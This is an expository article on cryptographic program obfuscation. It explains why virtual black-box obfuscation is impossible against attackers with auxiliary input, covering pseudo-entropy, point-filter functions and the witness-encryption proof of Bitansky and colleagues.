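# Impossibility of virtual black-box obfuscation with auxiliary input

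## What virtual black-box obfuscation promises, and why the attacker's other knowledge matters

Program obfuscation rewrites a program so that it still runs and gives the same answers, but its code is of no use to anyone who reads it. Software makers have used rough versions for decades, mostly to slow down people who copy their products or look for secrets in them. Around 2000, cryptographers began asking whether a rewritten program could come with a proof that reading its code gives no advantage over merely running it. The strongest of the standard promises of this kind is virtual black-box (VBB) obfuscation, under which someone who holds the rewritten code should be no better off than someone who can only give inputs to a sealed box and see its outputs.

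No method can achieve virtual black-box obfuscation for all programs. For many ordinary cryptographic programs, it is also impossible when the attacker may have other information, called auxiliary input. Goldwasser and Kalai (2005) proved such results for several natural types of function in *On the Impossibility of Obfuscation with Auxiliary Input*. In *The Impossibility of Obfuscation with Auxiliary Input or a Universal Simulator*, Bitansky, Canetti and colleagues (2014) extended them to every family of pseudorandom functions (keyed functions whose outputs look random to anyone without the key), assuming that a weaker kind of obfuscation is possible.

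### A password checker

Suppose a program holds a secret password x, a string of n bits. On input y, it outputs 1 if y = x and 0 otherwise. A function like this, which is zero everywhere except at one secret input, is called a point function. Point functions are among the simplest functions that people have tried to obfuscate.

The simplest way to write the checker is to store the password x in the code and compare the user's input to it, but then anyone who gets the file can read the password. The usual remedy is to store a hash of x, a scrambled value that is easy to compute from x but hard to reverse, and compare it with the hash of whatever the user types. This is better, but whether it counts as obfuscation depends on what someone who steals the file should be unable to do.

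Requiring that the thief be unable to find x is too strict. If x is a dictionary word, the thief can run the program on every word in the dictionary until it outputs 1, and no rewriting can prevent this because the rewritten program still has to work. The requirement is also too weak, because a hash might reveal the first half of x and still leave the whole of x hard to find. The right standard is that the thief should do no better than a stranger at the login prompt who can type as many guesses as time allows. If x is a random 128-bit string and the stranger wants only its first bit, the chance of naming that bit correctly after q guesses is at most 1/2 + q/2^128, so a trillion guesses improve on a coin toss by at most about 3 × 10^-27. If the thief could use the code to name the bit 51% of the time, the code would have leaked information about x.

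### The three conditions

In 2001, Barak, Goldreich and colleagues turned this comparison into a definition in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*. It applies to circuits, which are programs written as networks of AND, OR and NOT gates with a fixed input length. An obfuscator O is a randomised algorithm that turns a circuit C into another circuit O(C) and meets three conditions.

- **Same function.** O(C) gives the same output as C on every input.
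- **Polynomial growth.** There is a fixed polynomial p such that the size of O(C) is at most p(|C|), where |C| is the size of C. Without this condition the problem is trivial, because O could print a complete table of C's outputs. Such a table gives away nothing beyond input-output behaviour, but for 128-bit inputs it has 2^128 rows.
- **Simulation.** For every efficient attacker A there is an efficient algorithm S, the simulator, and a negligible function α, such that for every circuit C

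$$\Big|\Pr[A(O(C)) = 1] - \Pr[S^{C}(1^{|C|}) = 1]\Big| \le \alpha(|C|).$$

The first probability is the chance that the attacker outputs 1 after reading the obfuscated code, and the second is the chance that the simulator outputs 1. S^C means that S can submit inputs to C and receive the outputs but never sees any code, and the string 1^{|C|} gives S only the size of the circuit. "Efficient" means running in time polynomial in the size of the problem, and "negligible" means shrinking faster than one over any polynomial. So if an attacker reads the code and outputs a yes-or-no answer, some algorithm that can only submit inputs and see outputs gives that answer with almost exactly the same probability.

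In Goldwasser and Kalai's equivalent wording, the attacker tries to compute a predicate π(C), a yes/no fact about the hidden circuit C, and the simulator must compute it correctly about as often as the attacker does. For the password checker, π(C) might be the first bit of x.

The order of the quantifiers is important later. The simulator is chosen after the attacker A, so its design can depend on exactly how A works, but before the circuit C, so the same simulator must work for every C.

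It may seem odd to protect only single bits. The reason is that a more generous definition collapses at once. In the journal version of the paper, Barak, Goldreich and colleagues (2012) point out that an attacker whose output may be a long string can simply print O(C), a working program for the function. For a function that is hard to learn from queries, no simulator can print anything comparable. One-bit outputs are the weakest requirement of the four they consider, and since they wanted to prove impossibility, the weakest requirement gave the strongest theorem. (At the other extreme, a function that one can learn exactly from a few queries is trivial to obfuscate: query it, then write a fresh program from the answers.)

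A still weaker variant lets the simulator depend on the desired error, so for every polynomial p there is a simulator that comes within 1/p(n) of the attacker. Wee's (2005) construction for point functions, in *On Obfuscating Point Functions*, meets this weaker definition. General obfuscation is still impossible under it, and Goldwasser and Kalai's negative results also apply.

### What the first impossibility result left standing

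Barak and colleagues showed in the same 2001 paper that no obfuscator meets all three conditions for all circuits. From any one-way function (easy to compute, hard to invert), they built a family of functions, each with a hidden bit. Anyone who has a program for the function can compute the bit, no matter how the program is written, but someone who can only query the function cannot guess it much better than chance. They started from a pair of programs, one of which tests the code of the other. Giving the obfuscator unlimited computing time does not help, because the bit can be computed from every program for the function.

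This rules out a universal obfuscator. The paper calls its counterexample "somewhat contrived", and it is hard to imagine anyone wanting to protect such a function for its own sake. The paper also constructs signature schemes, encryption schemes and pseudorandom functions that meet the usual security definitions, but whose key can be recovered by anyone with any program that computes them. These were also designed for the purpose. They show that no method works for all pseudorandom functions, but they don't show that no method works for the ones people use.

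In an informal essay on the paper, Barak argued that practitioners should not dismiss this result. If a component adds two numbers correctly through months of trials, it will probably keep doing so for ordinary users. Trials give no such assurance for a security component with no exact specification, because an attacker will look for the strange inputs that the testers never thought of. Obfuscation therefore needs a definition that holds up in any use, and if the natural one is impossible, somebody has to find another. Barak did not claim that every obfuscated program is insecure.

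Canetti in 1997 and Wee in 2005 had shown how to obfuscate point functions under various complexity assumptions. By 2005, it therefore seemed possible that the functions known to be impossible to obfuscate were unusual, and that most functions of interest could be obfuscated. This mattered a great deal because the uses that had made obfuscation attractive involve keyed functions. For instance, one could publish an obfuscated version of a secret-key encryption program, so that everyone could encrypt but only the owner of the key could decrypt.

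### Adding auxiliary input

Goldwasser and Kalai argued that the hopeful reading was probably wrong, and they did it by changing the definition in a way that looks small on paper. They hand the attacker an extra string z, of polynomial length, and hand the same string to the simulator. The inequality becomes

$$\Big|\Pr[A(O(C), z) = \pi(C,z)] - \Pr[S^{C}(1^{n}, z) = \pi(C,z)]\Big| < \mu(n),$$

where n is the input length and μ is again a negligible function.

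Because the simulator also receives z, nothing that z reveals by itself counts against the obfuscator. If z is the password, both the attacker and the simulator know it, so the inequality holds. An obfuscator fails only if the attacker can learn a bit from the code and z that the simulator cannot learn from queries and z. Since S comes before z in the order of quantifiers, a single simulator has to work for every z.

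The definition has two versions, which differ in what z may depend on.

With **dependent auxiliary input**, the inequality must hold for every circuit C in the class and every z, including a z computed from C.

With **independent auxiliary input**, z is fixed before C is drawn at random from its class. The probabilities in the inequality are now taken over that draw as well as over the coin tosses of A, S and O. The attacker's extra string may depend on the public family of functions but not on the particular member drawn.

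The independent definition is the weaker of the two for two reasons: z carries no information about the hidden circuit, and the simulator need only succeed for a randomly drawn C. Bitansky and colleagues remark that it is unclear how to require independence and still demand success on every C, because once the guarantee covers each circuit separately, z may happen to be the string that suits that circuit. They also use a sensible intermediate definition, in which the circuit is random but z may depend on it.

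Goldwasser and Kalai require the guarantee to hold only for a circuit drawn at random from its class. Most of the intended uses involve a random draw anyway, since picking a circuit from a class of decryption or signing programs just means picking a secret key. The weaker requirement also makes their impossibility result stronger, because ruling out a weak guarantee rules out any stronger one.

### Bob's programs

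Goldwasser and Kalai give two examples of office delegation in which the attacker's auxiliary input z is another obfuscated program. They use these examples to answer the objection that a careful designer might keep z from the attacker by releasing only the obfuscated program.

In the first, Alice has a secret decryption key SK. She wants her assistant Bob to read her mail about travel and nothing else, so she writes a program that decrypts a message with SK and outputs the text only if it starts with "subject:travel". She obfuscates the program and gives it to Bob. A month later she wants him to handle recruiting too, so she gives him a second obfuscated program, which uses the same key and differs only in the subject line it checks for.

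The 2001 definition covers each program alone, but not the two together. Alice needs a guarantee that anything Bob can work out from both programs he could also work out by querying the travel program while holding the obfuscated recruiting program. The obfuscated recruiting program is z, and since it contains SK, it is dependent auxiliary input. Bob probably also holds other things that come from SK. If the scheme is public-key, he has Alice's public key, and he may have a mailbox full of ciphertexts.

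In the other example, Alice lets Bob sign documents about personal matters for her, and Carol lets him sign documents about student affairs for her. Each gives him an obfuscated signing program that checks a document's subject before signing. The two programs share no secrets, so from Carol's point of view Alice's program is independent auxiliary input. However carefully Carol protects her own key, she cannot control what other information Bob has.

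A designer can sometimes avoid the dependent case by never issuing two programs under the same key and never publishing anything else derived from that key. The independent case is almost impossible to avoid, because z can be any string that existed before Carol chose her key, and every attacker already has some data of that kind.

A similar problem arises in cryptographic protocols. In a zero-knowledge proof, a prover convinces a verifier that a statement is true while revealing nothing else. Bitansky and colleagues consider such a proof in which one of the prover's messages contains an obfuscated program. To show that the protocol reveals nothing else, one would like to treat the verifier as an attacker on the obfuscation and use the simulator that the definition supplies. But the verifier has also seen the statement and the prover's other messages, so a definition without z does not apply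 to this verifier, and the proof cannot continue.

The idea of auxiliary input also comes from zero-knowledge. Security there likewise means that a simulator can reproduce whatever the verifier learns, and Goldreich and Oren added the string z to that definition in a 1994 paper. One can think of z as what the verifier remembers from earlier runs. Without it, one cannot show that a protocol stays safe when the parties run it twice in a row. The stronger definition became standard, and according to Goldwasser and Kalai, "zero-knowledge" and "auxiliary-input zero-knowledge" now mean the same thing. They applied the requirement to obfuscation nearly unchanged, but added the division into dependent and independent input.

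### Why z is not just part of the attacker

A natural objection, which nearly works, is that independent auxiliary input adds nothing to the 2001 definition. Cryptographers usually model an efficient attacker as a family of circuits, one for each input length, and each circuit may contain any fixed string of polynomial length. If z is fixed before the hidden program is drawn, one can write z into the attacker to get an ordinary attacker A_z with no auxiliary input. The 2001 definition already guarantees a simulator for A_z, so an impossibility theorem about independent auxiliary input would seem to be an impossibility theorem about the original definition.

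Goldwasser and Kalai deal with this in a footnote. The trouble is on the simulator's side. If A_z may have z built in, the simulator for A_z may have things built in too, and these can include the answer to a computation on z that no efficient algorithm could carry out. Call that answer f(z). Now imagine a z with three properties:

1. Given z and an obfuscated C, it is easy to compute some predicate π(C, z).
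2. Given z and only query access to C, it is hard to compute π(C, z).
3. Given z, query access to C, and also f(z), it is easy again.

The definitions with and without auxiliary input are not equivalent, because such a z breaks the obfuscator only under the first. With auxiliary input, a single simulator must work for every z, and it receives z as a plain string and cannot compute f(z) from it. Under the original definition, the simulator for A_z can have f(z) built in and so match the attacker.

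In the example of Bob's signing programs, let z be Alice's obfuscated program and let f(z) be her secret key SK1, which Bob should be unable to extract. If z is written into the attacker and the original definition is applied, the simulator may have SK1 written into it. The definition then guarantees only that whatever Bob learns from the two programs, he could have learned by querying Carol's program if he also knew Alice's secret key. This is useless, because it doesn't rule out Bob extracting that key. The definition with auxiliary input gives the simulator Alice's obfuscated program but not her key, which matches Bob's actual situation.

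Goldwasser and Kalai note that their impossibility proofs and examples all use a z of exactly this form. So their theorem for independent auxiliary input does not rule out VBB obfuscation of natural functions under the original 2001 definition. How much weight to give the auxiliary-input requirement is partly a matter of taste, but Bitansky and colleagues strengthened the case for it by proving it equivalent to requiring one universal simulator that works from the attacker's code.

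### The weaker notion

Barak and colleagues also proposed a weaker goal that their counterexample does not rule out. An indistinguishability obfuscator (iO) must still preserve a circuit's function and increase its size at most polynomially. The simulation requirement is replaced by a requirement that no efficient algorithm can tell apart the obfuscated forms of two circuits of the same size that compute the same function, except with negligible advantage. iO guarantees nothing directly about two circuits that compute different functions.

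For the password checker, this means that an obfuscated version of the lazy program, with x sitting in its code, must look like an obfuscated version of any other program of the same size that accepts only x. If some such program hides x well, the obfuscated lazy program hides it too, but iO doesn't settle whether such a program exists. Still, iO is a powerful tool. Bitansky and colleagues assume that it exists and use it to construct the string z that defeats VBB obfuscation.

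## The gap between holding a short program and querying it

The obfuscated program O(C) must still compute C, so anyone who holds it has a program that gives the right output on every input. The polynomial-growth condition limits the length of this program to m bits. Someone who can only query C may collect many outputs, but for a large class of functions no efficient method turns those outputs into a correct program of m bits or fewer. This is true even when the program only has to be right on one fixed, public list of inputs.

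The impossibility proofs of Goldwasser and Kalai and of Bitansky and colleagues rely on this gap. The gap alone does not contradict the definition of VBB obfuscation, which protects only yes/no facts, whereas a program is a long string. In both papers, the auxiliary input lets anyone who holds a short program learn a single secret bit.

### Counting programs

The gap is easiest to see for a truly random function, which assigns each input an independent, uniformly random 128-bit output. Suppose the obfuscated program is 8,000,000 bits (one megabyte) long, and let the set I contain 62,501 inputs.

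There are at most 2^8,000,000 programs of 8,000,000 bits, including shorter programs padded to that length. Each program produces exactly one list of outputs on I. There are 2^(128 × 62,501) = 2^8,000,128 possible lists, and the random function is equally likely to produce any of them. The chance that some program of this length reproduces the random function on I is therefore at most 2^8,000,000 / 2^8,000,128 = 2^-128, or about 3 × 10^-39.

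Someone with query access can ask for all 62,501 outputs and write them down, but the table takes up 1,000,016 bytes, 16 more than the obfuscated program. If the input list I had only 1,000 inputs, the table would take 16,000 bytes and would fit inside a one-megabyte program with plenty of room for the lookup code, and the gap would disappear. So I must be long enough that its outputs do not fit into m bits, but it never has to be much longer than that. For a one-gigabyte program, 62,500,001 inputs are enough.

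The same counting argument works for outputs that are not uniformly random, provided they are unpredictable enough, as measured by min-entropy. A random quantity has min-entropy at least p bits if no single value has probability above 2^-p. A uniformly random 128-bit string has 128 bits of min-entropy. A string that is all zeros half the time and uniformly random otherwise has slightly less than one bit, even though it can take a huge number of values. Min-entropy is the right measure here because a tiny program that prints zeros would match that string half the time.

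Now suppose that the list of outputs on I has min-entropy at least m + k. Any one program of m bits matches the list with probability at most 2^-(m+k), and there are at most 2^m such programs, so the probability that some program matches is at most

$$2^{m} \cdot 2^{-(m+k)} = 2^{-k}.$$

The bound concerns whether a matching program exists, so unlimited computing time does not help anyone find one. In the example, m is 8,000,000 and k is 128.

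### Pseudo-entropy

The count does not apply directly to a pseudorandom function (PRF). A PRF with a 128-bit key has at most 2^128 possible lists of outputs on I, so the min-entropy of the list is at most 128 bits, far below 8,000,128. The ordinary PRF program with the key written into it is also a short program that matches the outputs. But nobody who lacks the key can tell the outputs from random ones, and Goldwasser and Kalai built a definition on this.

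Under their definition, a family of circuits has pseudo-entropy at least p(n) if, for every input length n, there is a list I of polynomially many inputs and, for every circuit C in the family, a random list of substitute values Y = (Y₁, …, Yₜ), one for each input in I, such that:

1. Y has min-entropy at least p(n).
2. For a randomly drawn C, no efficient algorithm can tell the real outputs C(I) from the substitutes Y, except with negligible advantage.

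The algorithm in the second condition, called a distinguisher, never sees any code. In Goldwasser and Kalai's version, it receives a list that is either C(I) or Y, and it can query C through a box that returns an error mark on inputs in I. Bitansky and colleagues instead give the distinguisher a box containing either C or a copy of C whose outputs on I have been replaced with Y. The two versions are equivalent because I is short enough for the distinguisher to query in full.

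The list I is the same for the whole family, but the substitutes may depend on C and need not look like random bits. A PRF's outputs must look random on any input a distinguisher chooses. Pseudo-entropy concerns only the inputs in I, and the outputs there need only be indistinguishable from a distribution with high min-entropy.

The pseudo-entropy of a family is super-polynomial if, for every polynomial p, some list I gives the family at least p(n) bits, with a longer list for a larger p. The impossibility theorems use this stronger property because an obfuscator may lengthen a program by any polynomial factor. Kalai gives the full proofs in her doctoral thesis, *Attacks on the Fiat-Shamir Paradigm and Program Obfuscation* (2006). In each proof, she takes the obfuscator, finds a polynomial limit on the length of its output, and only then chooses I, making it long enough that the pseudo-entropy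 exceeds that limit by n bits.

With this definition, the gap for keyed functions follows from the count in a few lines. Suppose that some efficient algorithm Q, with only query access to C, could output a program of at most m bits that agrees with C on I, and that it succeeded with probability ε. Then one could build a distinguisher out of Q:

1. Run Q, and answer its queries from the box.
2. Take the program that Q outputs and run it on every input in I.
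3. Compare the results with the box's own outputs on I, and answer "real" if they all agree.

If the box contains the real C, the distinguisher answers "real" with probability ε. If the outputs on I are substitutes with min-entropy m + k, it answers "real" with probability at most 2^-k, because the probability that some m-bit program matches them is at most 2^-k. This bound holds even if Q queries every input in I, because the answers must still fit into m bits. The two probabilities can differ only negligibly, so ε is at most 2^-k plus a negligible amount.

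The distinguisher is efficient only if the test in step 2 takes little computation. In the example, a circuit that fits in 8,000,000 bits has fewer than 8,000,000 gates, so running it on 62,501 inputs takes at most about 5 × 10^11 gate evaluations. Trying every 128-bit key would take about 3 × 10^38 trials.

### Which families qualify

Goldwasser and Kalai list three kinds of family with super-polynomial pseudo-entropy: every family of PRFs, randomised signature schemes, and secure encryption schemes. For signatures and encryption, the program must generate its randomness by applying a secret PRF to the message.

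For a PRF, let I be any t inputs and let Y be t independent, uniformly random outputs. By the definition of a PRF, no efficient algorithm can tell when Y replaces the real outputs on I. Y has 128t bits of min-entropy if each output is 128 bits long, but only t bits if each output is a single bit, in which case the one-megabyte example would take 8,000,128 inputs instead of 62,501.

A signature scheme lets the holder of a secret key SK sign messages so that anyone with the matching public key can check them. In a randomised scheme, the signer tosses coins, so a message can have many valid signatures. Goldwasser and Kalai require only one bit of min-entropy in the signature for every key and message, which means no single signature comes up more than half the time. To get a program with one fixed output per message, they add the key s of a PRF f to the signing key and have the program sign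 M with the coins f_s(M).

The proof that these signing programs have super-polynomial pseudo-entropy goes as follows.

Let I be any t messages M₁, …, Mₜ, and let the substitute Yᵢ be a signature on Mᵢ under the same key SK but with fresh, truly random coins. Each Yᵢ takes any particular value with probability at most 1/2, and the coins are independent, so the whole list takes any particular value with probability at most 2^-t. The list therefore has at least t bits of min-entropy.

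A distinguisher cannot tell the real signatures on I from the substitutes. Goldwasser and Kalai justify this in one sentence by appealing to the pseudorandomness of f. Written out, the argument takes two replacements. In the real situation, all coins come from f_s, both for the signatures on I and for the signatures that the distinguisher requests on other messages. The first replacement swaps f_s everywhere for a truly random function. A distinguisher that detected this would break the PRF, because an attacker could generate SK, run the distinguisher, and take the coins from the function it was trying to identify. After the replacement, the coins for messages in I are fresh and independent of all the others, so the list on I is distributed exactly like Y. The second replacement restores f_s, but only for messages outside I. By the same reasoning, the distinguisher cannot detect this either,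 and it now receives exactly what the definition prescribes for the substitutes.

**The length of the list.** Since t can be any polynomial, the pseudo-entropy exceeds every polynomial.

The one-megabyte example needs 8,000,128 messages if each signature has one bit of min-entropy, and 62,501 if each has 128 bits. The proof does not rely on signatures being hard to forge. Goldwasser and Kalai state the claim for secure schemes, but Kalai's thesis proves it for every randomised scheme.

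Signatures also show why the definition does not require the substitutes to look like random bits. Anyone with the public key can check a signature, and a random string would fail the check. The real signatures and the substitutes both pass, but an outsider cannot tell which of the many valid signatures this particular program would produce.

For encryption, Kalai proves the case where the sender and receiver share a secret key. The substitutes are encryptions of random n-bit messages instead of the messages in I. The receiver can decrypt only if different messages have different ciphertexts, so each substitute has n bits of min-entropy. Because the encryption is secure, no efficient algorithm can tell the encryption of one message from that of another, so the distinguisher can't tell the substitutes from the real ciphertexts.

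The 2005 paper also lists public-key encryption, where C takes its coins from the secret PRF. Anyone who has the public key can write a short program that encrypts, but that program would use its own coins, so its ciphertexts would differ from those of C.

Goldwasser and Kalai cover decryption programs, which are not on the list, with a separate proof. In that proof, I consists of ciphertexts made under one particular public key, so I cannot be the same for the whole family.

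### Which families do not

There is no gap for a function that can be learned from queries. For example, suppose a circuit reads 128 bits and outputs the parity of a secret subset of them, which is 1 if the subset contains an odd number of ones and 0 otherwise. An input with a single 1 produces the output 1 exactly when the position of that 1 belongs to the subset, so 128 queries are enough to find the subset and write a very short program for the function. A distinguisher can do this and check whether the outputs on I agree with its program. Real outputs always agree, while substitutes with 128 + k bits of min-entropy agree with probability at most 2^-k. The family therefore cannot have super-polynomial pseudo-entropy, and the same reasoning applies to every family that an efficient algorithm can learn exactly.

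Wee proved that these learnable functions are the only ones anyone can obfuscate against attackers with long outputs, such as the attacker in the previous section who prints O(C).

However, a function that is hard to learn may still have no pseudo-entropy. Goldwasser and Kalai point out that the pseudo-entropy is zero when a function is hard to compute but easy to verify. For example, suppose a signature scheme allows exactly one valid signature for each message, and the signing program attaches its public key to every output. A distinguisher can then run the public check on the list it receives. Real signatures always pass, but any substitutes with at least one bit of min-entropy must differ from the real list at least half the time, and then they fail. Such a function may well be impossible to obfuscate, but this argument does not prove it.

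The password checker from the previous section, which outputs 1 only on its secret password x, also falls outside the definition. If x is a random 128-bit string and I is a fixed list of 62,501 inputs, the chance that x is on the list is about 2 × 10^-34. Otherwise the outputs on I are all zeros, and a program that always outputs 0 reproduces them. Substitute outputs with even one bit of min-entropy would be all zeros at most half the time, so a distinguisher could detect them by checking for a 1.

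The password checker is nonetheless hard to learn, since no one can write a fully correct copy without finding x. It lacks pseudo-entropy because it differs from the all-zero program only on input x, and a list I of inputs fixed before x is drawn almost certainly misses x. Barak, Bitansky and colleagues (2014), in *Obfuscation for Evasive Functions*, call a family evasive if, on any fixed input, a randomly drawn member outputs 0 with overwhelming probability. Every evasive family lacks pseudo-entropy for the same reason.

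## Auxiliary input that depends on the hidden program

The obfuscated program O(C) is a short program that matches the hidden circuit C on the list I, and someone who can only query C cannot produce such a program. Goldwasser and Kalai used this difference to hide a secret bit b in the auxiliary input z. Recovering b from z requires a program of at most m bits that gives the same outputs as C on every input in I, where m is the largest size that O(C) can have. The attacker uses O(C) to recover b. The simulator receives the same z but has no such program, so it can only guess b and is right about half the time.

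The lock tests each inserted program against C's outputs on I, so z depends on C. These outputs can be public because the simulator could get them by querying C. Copying them into a program does not help the simulator, because that program would be too long for the lock to accept.

The hard part is hiding b. If the lock is an ordinary program that tests its input and then prints b, anyone, including the simulator, can find b by reading the code. The 2005 and 2014 papers use the same lock but differ in how they hide b.

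### Point-filter functions

A type of puzzle belongs to the class NP if a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, even though finding one may take a very long time. A correct solution is called a witness. For example, if the puzzle x is a logical formula in a thousand true/false variables, a witness is an assignment of values that makes the formula true. The puzzles of one type that have a witness form a language L.

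For each language L in NP, Goldwasser and Kalai define a class of point-filter functions. Each function in the class has a public puzzle x and a secret bit b, and it works as follows on an input w:

$$\delta_{x,b}(w) = \begin{cases} (x,b) & \text{if } w \text{ is a witness for } x,\\ x & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Unlike a point function such as the password checker, a point-filter function may output its bit on exponentially many inputs instead of one, and the public puzzle x may reveal a lot about those inputs.

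In the lock for C, the puzzle is the list I together with the outputs C(I). A witness is any circuit of at most m bits that produces those outputs on the inputs in I. A proposed circuit can be checked by running it once on each input, so this type of puzzle is in NP.

### The either/or result

If someone could obfuscate the lock itself, b would be safe from the simulator. Goldwasser and Kalai did not know whether this was possible, so their Theorem 10 covers both cases. It states that at least one of the following is true:

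1. For every NP-complete language L, the point-filter functions of L cannot be obfuscated with dependent auxiliary input.
2. No family with super-polynomial pseudo-entropy can be obfuscated with dependent auxiliary input. (These are the families, such as PRFs, whose outputs on a long enough list look too unpredictable to fit into any short program.)

A language is NP-complete if one can efficiently translate every NP puzzle into a puzzle of that type. An obfuscator for the point-filter functions of one NP-complete language therefore gives an obfuscator for all locks, if the translation also translates witnesses. Kalai assumes that it does, which is true of most known NP-complete languages.

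The proof supposes that both statements are false. Then there is an obfuscator for locks and an obfuscator O for some family with super-polynomial pseudo-entropy. Let z be an obfuscated lock for a random C from that family, with a random bit b inside. The attacker opens the lock with O(C) and reads b. Suppose some simulator, given z and queries to C, could guess b noticeably better than chance. This leads to a contradiction in four steps.

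1. Replace C's outputs on I with substitutes Y whose min-entropy is more than m + n, where n is the input length. Make the same change inside the lock. The simulator must still guess b about as well as before, because a noticeable drop would give an efficient way to tell the real outputs from the substitutes.
2. Give the guesser the full code of C instead of query access. This can only help.
3. The guesser is now an attacker on the obfuscated lock who holds C as auxiliary input. Because the obfuscation of the lock is secure, some other algorithm can guess b almost as well with only query access to the lock.
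4. A lock that one can only query gives no information about b until someone inserts a matching program. The algorithm must therefore find a program of at most m bits that produces Y. By the counting argument, no such program exists except with probability at most 2^-n.

The third step requires the lock's obfuscator to withstand dependent auxiliary input, because the substitutes Y inside the lock may depend on C, and the attacker on the lock holds C.

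The proof shows that the two obfuscators cannot both exist, but it does not show which one is impossible. If locks cannot be obfuscated, the simulator may be able to read b out of any lock, and z is then useless against O(C). In 2005 it was therefore still possible that PRFs could be obfuscated and locks could not, that the reverse was true, or that neither could be obfuscated.

The theorem needs no unproven assumption, such as the existence of one-way functions. It implies that an obfuscator for the point-filter functions of a single NP-complete language, though itself a positive result, would rule out obfuscation with dependent auxiliary input for every family of PRFs and for the randomised signing and encryption programs of the previous section. Goldwasser and Kalai therefore listed the question of whether such an obfuscator exists as a direction for future work.

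### Decryption programs

Goldwasser and Kalai's Theorem 11 has the same either/or form, but applies to decryption programs instead of families with super-polynomial pseudo-entropy. They state it for every secure encryption scheme. The proof in Kalai's thesis covers CCA2-secure schemes, in which a ciphertext hides its message even from an attacker who can get any other ciphertext decrypted.

Decryption needs its own proof because the lock has to use ciphertexts made under the particular key. The maker of the lock encrypts t different messages and shuffles the ciphertexts. The lock opens for any program of at most m bits that decrypts every ciphertext correctly. An obfuscated decryption program does this.

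To show that the simulator cannot open the lock, the proof pairs the ciphertexts with the same messages in a different random order. By CCA2 security, no efficient algorithm can tell whether a ciphertext is paired with its own message or a different one, even if it can have other ciphertexts decrypted. There are t! equally likely orders but at most 2^m programs of m bits. When t is larger than m + n, orders far outnumber programs, so almost certainly no m-bit program produces the wrong pairing. The rest of the proof follows the same steps as before.

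A smaller t is enough for a one-megabyte decryption program. About 461,000 ciphertexts have more than 2^8,000,128 possible orders, so the chance that some program of that length matches a random order is below 2^-128.

### A condition under which the locks are safe

Goldwasser and Kalai also found a condition that would settle which of the two cases holds. Suppose that for each puzzle x in a language L there is a bit B(x, r), which depends on x and on a random string r and has two properties:

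1. Anyone who has a witness for x can compute B(x, r) efficiently.
2. Any algorithm that predicts B(x, r) slightly better than chance for random r can be converted into an algorithm that finds a witness for x.

They call B a hard-core predicate for L. Their Theorem 13 states that if L has one, then the point-filter functions of L can be obfuscated with dependent auxiliary input, in the weaker sense where the simulator comes within any chosen error 1/p(n) of the attacker.

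In Kalai's construction, the maker of the lock picks r, computes B(x, r) from a witness, and stores x, r and a masked bit b′. The masked bit is b if B(x, r) = 0 and the opposite of b if B(x, r) = 1. Given a valid witness, the program recomputes B(x, r) and recovers b. A user without a witness sees b′, which does not reveal b without B(x, r).

The simulator runs the attacker on both possible values of b′ and checks whether the attacker behaves differently. If so, the attacker's behaviour helps to predict B(x, r), so by the second property the simulator can find a witness, put it into the lock and learn b. If the behaviour is essentially the same, the simulator can give the attacker a random bit in place of b′.

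Such a B is hard to find for an NP-complete language because every witness for x must give the same bit. If each x had only one witness, one could use the parity of a random subset of the witness's bits, by a theorem Oded Goldreich and Leonid Levin proved in 1989. But a logical formula can have many satisfying assignments, and two different assignments give different parities for half of the random subsets. Many users with a valid witness would therefore get the wrong bit.

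### Witness encryption

Garg, Gentry and two colleagues introduced a more modest kind of lock in 2013, called witness encryption. The sender encrypts a bit b to a puzzle x instead of to a person's public key. In the definition that Bitansky and colleagues use, a witness encryption scheme for a language L has an encryption algorithm Enc and a decryption algorithm Dec, both efficient, with two guarantees:

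1. If w is a witness for x, then Dec recovers b from Enc_x(b) and w, except with negligible probability.
2. If x has no witness, then no efficient algorithm can tell Enc_x(0) from Enc_x(1), except with negligible advantage.

The definition does not guarantee that b stays hidden when x has a witness that nobody can find. This looks like a serious problem for the attack, because the puzzle made from C's real outputs always has a witness, namely O(C).

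Extractable witness encryption, a stronger version, closes the gap by requiring that anyone who can tell the two encryptions apart can also find a witness. Goldwasser, Kalai and three colleagues observed in 2013 that it is enough to obfuscate point-filter functions with dependent auxiliary input. Together with Theorem 10, this result ruled out obfuscation for every family with super-polynomial pseudo-entropy. Bitansky and colleagues then showed that ordinary witness encryption is enough, using essentially the same proof as in 2005.

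Garg, Gentry and their colleagues showed that ordinary witness encryption also follows from indistinguishability obfuscation (iO), which is weaker than virtual black-box obfuscation. To encrypt b to the puzzle x, one applies iO to the 2005 point-filter function with puzzle x and bit b. If x has no witness, the function outputs x on every input whether b is 0 or 1. The programs for b = 0 and b = 1 then have the same size and compute the same function, so iO makes them indistinguishable.

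### The 2014 theorem

Theorem 4.1 of Bitansky and colleagues states that, if witness encryption exists for an NP-complete language, no family with super-polynomial pseudo-entropy can be VBB-obfuscated with dependent auxiliary input. This holds even if the obfuscator only has to work for a randomly drawn member of the family.

Take any candidate obfuscator O for such a family, and let m be the largest size of its output. Let k be the security parameter, which is 128 in the running example. Since the pseudo-entropy exceeds every polynomial, there is a list I on which no efficient algorithm can tell C's outputs from substitutes Y with min-entropy at least m + k. Now define the language

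$$\mathcal{L} = \{\, (x_i)_{i \in I} : \text{some circuit of size at most } m \text{ outputs } x_i \text{ on each } i \in I \,\}.$$

This language is in NP because one can check a circuit by running it on I. Witness encryption for an NP-complete language therefore gives witness encryption for this one.

The auxiliary input is z = Enc_x(b), where x is the list C(I) and b is a random bit. The obfuscated program O(C) is a circuit of size at most m that outputs C(I) on I, so it is a witness for x. The attacker runs Dec on z and O(C) and gets b almost every time.

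It remains to show that no simulator can do this. Suppose that an efficient simulator S, given z and query access to C, guesses b with probability 1/2 + ε. Use S to build a distinguisher with access to a box, which contains either C or a copy of C whose outputs on I have been replaced by Y:

1. Query the box on every input in I and call the resulting list x.
2. Toss a coin to get b, and compute Enc_x(b).
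3. Run S on Enc_x(b), answering its queries from the box, and check whether its guess equals b.

If the box contains C, this is the situation S was built for, and the guess is right with probability 1/2 + ε. If the box contains the copy with substitutes, the guess must be right with probability at least 1/2 + ε − ν₁ for some negligible ν₁, because otherwise the distinguisher would tell real outputs from substitutes, which pseudo-entropy rules out.

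With the substitutes, however, the puzzle is x = Y. By the counting argument, Y has a witness with probability at most 2^-k. If it has none, the second guarantee of witness encryption applies, and S guesses b with probability at most 1/2 + ν₂ for another negligible ν₂. Combining the two bounds gives

$$\tfrac12 + \varepsilon - \nu_1 \;\le\; \tfrac12 + \nu_2 + 2^{-k}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \varepsilon \;\le\; \nu_1 + \nu_2 + 2^{-k}.$$

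The simulator's advantage ε is therefore negligible, while the attacker succeeds almost always. That breaks the VBB condition.

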